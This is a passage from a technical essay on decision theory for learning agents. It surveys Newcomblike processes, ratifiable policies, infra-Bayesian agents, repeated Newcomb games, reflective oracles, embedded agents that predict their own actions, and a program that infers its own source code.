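The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. In a Newcomblike decision process, they can also depend directly on the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. In one of the paper's examples, drivers who know that a certain kind of self-driving car is always careful may cut in front of it more often, even though careful driving worked well when nobody expected it.

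In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the clear box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. If the agent's policy is to take one box with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p, whichever action the agent then draws. The average payoffs are:

```
taking one box:         10p
taking both boxes:      10p + 5
following the policy:   5 + 5p
```

The best policy is to take one box every time, which pays 10. But at any given p, taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking one. A learner that keeps trying both actions will notice this and shift towards two-boxing, and as it does, the opaque box will be empty more often. If the learner settles on a policy, it always takes both boxes and gets 5.

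Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A policy is ratifiable if every action it uses is a best action given that the agent follows that policy. If a value-based learner explores forever, increasingly favours the actions it rates highest, and settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy in this Newcomb's problem. A learner that stops exploring too early can get stuck on one-boxing, because it no longer finds out what two-boxing would pay.

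The result depends on the predictor knowing the agent's probabilities but not which action it will draw. If the forecast instead matches the actual choice with some fixed accuracy, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, as the paper notes. In the four-line world(), for example, a learner would eventually return 1.

A ratifiable policy exists whenever small changes in the policy cause only small changes in the environment, but a learner may never reach it. In Death in Damascus, where Death now predicts only the probability of each choice, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes its top-rated action can't settle on this policy. Softmax learners choose more randomly, favouring highly rated actions more strongly as a "temperature" setting falls. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem in which these learners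 almost surely never settle either.

Bell and colleagues made Aleppo slightly better in their experiments, so that the ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to go there two thirds of the time. They ran softmax learners for 5,000 rounds, with 20,000 runs for most cooling rates and 510,000 for each of several rates around an odd kink in the results. The learners reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough. In a second game, the learners played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the agent's probabilities, with a penalty for losing ten times the reward for winning. There they kept cycling between moves. Bell and colleagues suspect that the learners would never settle, but couldn't prove it.

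### Hypotheses that leave something out

Bell and colleagues suggested that a learner could avoid these problems by estimating the value of whole policies. Kosoy and Alex Appel had been developing a theory that evaluates policies, infra-Bayesianism. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explained why ordinary Bayesian learning is a poor fit for predictors. Its guarantees hold only if one of the learner's hypotheses describes the environment correctly. The learner has to be able to compute with all its hypotheses, so it is too complex to appear in any of them. An environment that contains a predictor of the learner is also too complex for any of them to describe.

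An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can therefore be incomplete. If the world is an endless string of bits, one hypothesis might be that every second bit is 0, with the others left unspecified. Formally, such a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. The agent scores each policy by its average payoff under the distribution in the set that is worst for that policy, and chooses the policy with the highest score.

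Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). They tested it on a version of Newcomb's problem with a reward of 1 in the clear box and either 10 or nothing in the opaque one. If the predictor has accuracy α, always taking only the opaque box gives an average reward of 10α, and always taking both gives 10(1 − α) + 1, so one-boxing is better when α is above 0.55. Over 1,000 simulated episodes, the agent switched from two-boxing to one-boxing at this accuracy.

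This improves on the value-based learners, but the agent didn't learn anything in the test. Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the fact that forecasts depend on its policy. Any method that compares policies using those facts would have made the same choices.

In another experiment, which had no predictor, the agent did have to learn. It chose between two gambles, and in risky worlds the one that usually paid better could also lose 1,000 points. When 99% of worlds were risky, an ordinary Bayesian learner that assumed only 1% were risky suffered a catastrophe 65% of the time, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution typically left it about 40 points short of the best policy, while a Bayesian learner that correctly assumed 1% fell 0.4 points short.

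### When the game repeats

An agent that can out-compute its predictor loses the million in a single game. Kosoy and Demski have debated whether it would do better if it learned over many rounds.

Kosoy's answer is that the learner finds out that taking one box now causes the predictor to fill the box later. In the simplest case, the forecast in each round is just the agent's choice in the previous round. Let γ be the value to the agent now of a dollar in the next round. Taking both boxes gains $1,000 now and costs $1,000,000 in the next round, so one-boxing is better when

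```
γ × 1,000,000 > 1,000
```

which holds for any γ above 0.001. An agent with a lower γ hardly cares about the future, and Kosoy thinks it is right to take both boxes. Kosoy is mainly interested in patient agents anyway, because an agent that starts out ignorant needs time to learn.

Demski agreed about predictors whose first forecast is a blind guess, but didn't think impatience could justify two-boxing in general. A predictor that has the agent's source code, or has reasoned about similar cases, might be right from the first round, and a predictable one-boxer would then earn more in that round. Demski also considered an agent that knows this is its last such problem. It has no later reward to protect, so it takes both boxes, and the predictor can foresee this. That removes the reason to take one box in the round before, and so on back towards the start.

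Kosoy asked how the agent would know that the predictor is right the first time. It would have to learn this, perhaps by meeting many predictors, which would make the game a repeated one. Kosoy also doubted that a much weaker predictor could be reliable, since the agent could calculate the prediction and do the opposite. Demski replied that the agent has no motive to do so. It could also decide early in its deliberation, while the predictor can still follow its reasoning. To learn when this helps, it could practise on small problems chosen at random, trying only to do well in the problem at hand.

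Kosoy thought this reasonable and described a way to do it with incomplete hypotheses. At the start of each round the predictor sees the agent's current state and simulates it, which works unless the agent runs programs that take too much computation to simulate. The agent can then learn the hypothesis that if it runs no such programs and takes one box, the box will be full. With the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, this hypothesis guarantees $1,000,000 a round. The agent could also learn exactly how the forecast depends on its state, but that hypothesis guarantees only $1,000 because it doesn't predict what the agent's state will be. A learner that maximises its guaranteed payoff therefore comes to take one box and avoid running programs the predictor can't simulate.

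Learning about the predictor is an attractive solution for an agent with enough practice, but it doesn't determine what an agent should do in a single game unlike anything it has met before.

### Reflective oracles

A predictor may also be learning about the agent. If each tries to calculate what the other will do, they face the same regress as two programs that run each other. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this regress with an oracle, an imagined device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the same oracle. The oracle O takes a probability p and a program that returns 0 or 1. O returns 1 if the program's chance of returning 1 is above p, and 0 if the chance is below p. If the chance is exactly p, O may answer at random.

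The random answers prevent contradictions. Consider a program that asks about itself and does the opposite:

```
def liar():
    return 1 - O(liar, 0.5)
```

If the oracle always returned 1, liar() would always return 0, and if it always returned 0, liar() would always return 1, so either answer would be wrong. But the oracle can return each answer half the time, because liar() then returns 1 with probability exactly 0.5. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle answers all such questions consistently.

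Their agents use the oracle to choose. Each agent has a function like world3(), which gives the payoff of an action while every other program in the world runs as usual. After rescaling the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, the agent defines a coin:

```
chance of heads = (1 + average payoff of 2 − average payoff of 1) / 2
```

It then asks whether the chance of heads is above one half. In Newcomb's problem with a separate predictor, action 2, taking both boxes, pays $1,000 more whatever the predictor forecasts. When payoffs are divided by the largest one, $1,001,000, the chance of heads is about 0.5005, so the agent takes both boxes. A predictor with the same oracle predicts this and leaves the opaque box empty.

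The oracle removes the regress, but Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still makes a causal intervention. When several such agents meet, they play a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain by changing only its own strategy. They therefore defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, even against a twin.

These agents know the world program. Agents that have to learn face a further difficulty, the grain of truth problem. A Bayesian player can be sure of learning to predict an opponent only if it gives the opponent's actual strategy some probability from the start. Adding that strategy to those the player considers possible changes the player's own best strategy, which the opponent must then add to those it considers, and so on. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use a reflective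 oracle to construct a class of strategies that needs no such additions. It contains every computable strategy and the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategy in the class they face.

Bayesian players with beliefs over this class come close to a Nash equilibrium when they repeatedly play a known game. Players who don't know the game also come close if they use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. No ordinary program can compute these strategies exactly. A program can approximate them ever more closely, but it can't calculate how close it has come.

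### Agents that predict their own actions

A learner could instead treat its own actions as events to predict. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct version, which applies AIXI's method of prediction to the whole sequence of actions and observations. But the agent's actions are too complex for its own hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes confident about an environment that just repeats each action back to it. They don't know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence.

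*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, from a team led by Google researchers, develops the idea for agents that interact with each other. A decoupled agent, such as AIXI, has beliefs about environments and treats its policy as separate from them, while an embedded agent has beliefs about universes that include its own policy. Observing its own behaviour can therefore change what an embedded agent expects from others. If the other player might have had the same training or independently reached the same solution, the agent's choice to cooperate is evidence that the other player will cooperate too.

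Embedded and decoupled agents can choose differently in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Let s be the agent's probability that the other player will make the same choice, whichever choice that is. With the payoffs used earlier, an embedded agent expects 2s from cooperating and 3 − 2s from defecting, so it cooperates when s is above 0.75. A decoupled agent defects whatever s is, as a CDT agent does.

The agent doesn't need to see the other player's code, and its designers don't need to tell it that the two are alike. Like AIXI, it gives simpler universes more weight, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description because one piece of code can serve for both. The paper proves that this weighting always makes the agent's policy informative about its environment.

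The paper also replaces reflective oracles with its own predictor, which can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. With it, the agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each does what is best according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. The proof doesn't guarantee cooperation. Experience corrects the agents' predictions about what happens, but the agents may remain wrong about actions they never take. Reaching an equilibrium based on the real similarities between the agents requires further conditions.

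These agents follow EDT, so they share its problems, such as abstaining in the smoking lesion problem. Predicting their own actions can also lead them to distrust themselves. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) combines EDT with reflective oracles and considers a strong swimmer who wants to reach another island. The best plan is to jump in and swim, but the agent predicts its later actions instead of planning them. If it thinks it might let itself sink, it stays ashore and never learns whether it would have swum. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in itself acts almost optimally, but found a gap in the proof. How such agents play against their own copies is still an open question.

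### A program that infers its own source

An agent may even be able to learn its own code. *Gauguin, Descartes, Bayes* (Chandra, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that repeatedly guesses its own source code. Unlike a quine, it contains no description of itself. Its only evidence is the list of its past guesses, and nobody tells it whether they were right. For each candidate program, it calculates the probability that the candidate would have made those guesses in that order.

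The agent usually begins with the simple theory that the predictor guesses at random and ignores the past. For roughly the first seven guesses, the agent also favours another wrong program over the correct one. This program takes past guesses into account but treats each as if it had been made with no earlier guesses to learn from. The agent almost always identifies the predictor's real code within 15 guesses.

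The program does get help from a built-in grammar that generates the candidates. The grammar can generate many programs, and the right one starts with only a tiny probability. Chandra and colleagues argue that any learner needs some built-in grammar, since learning one would require another grammar to describe the possible grammars.
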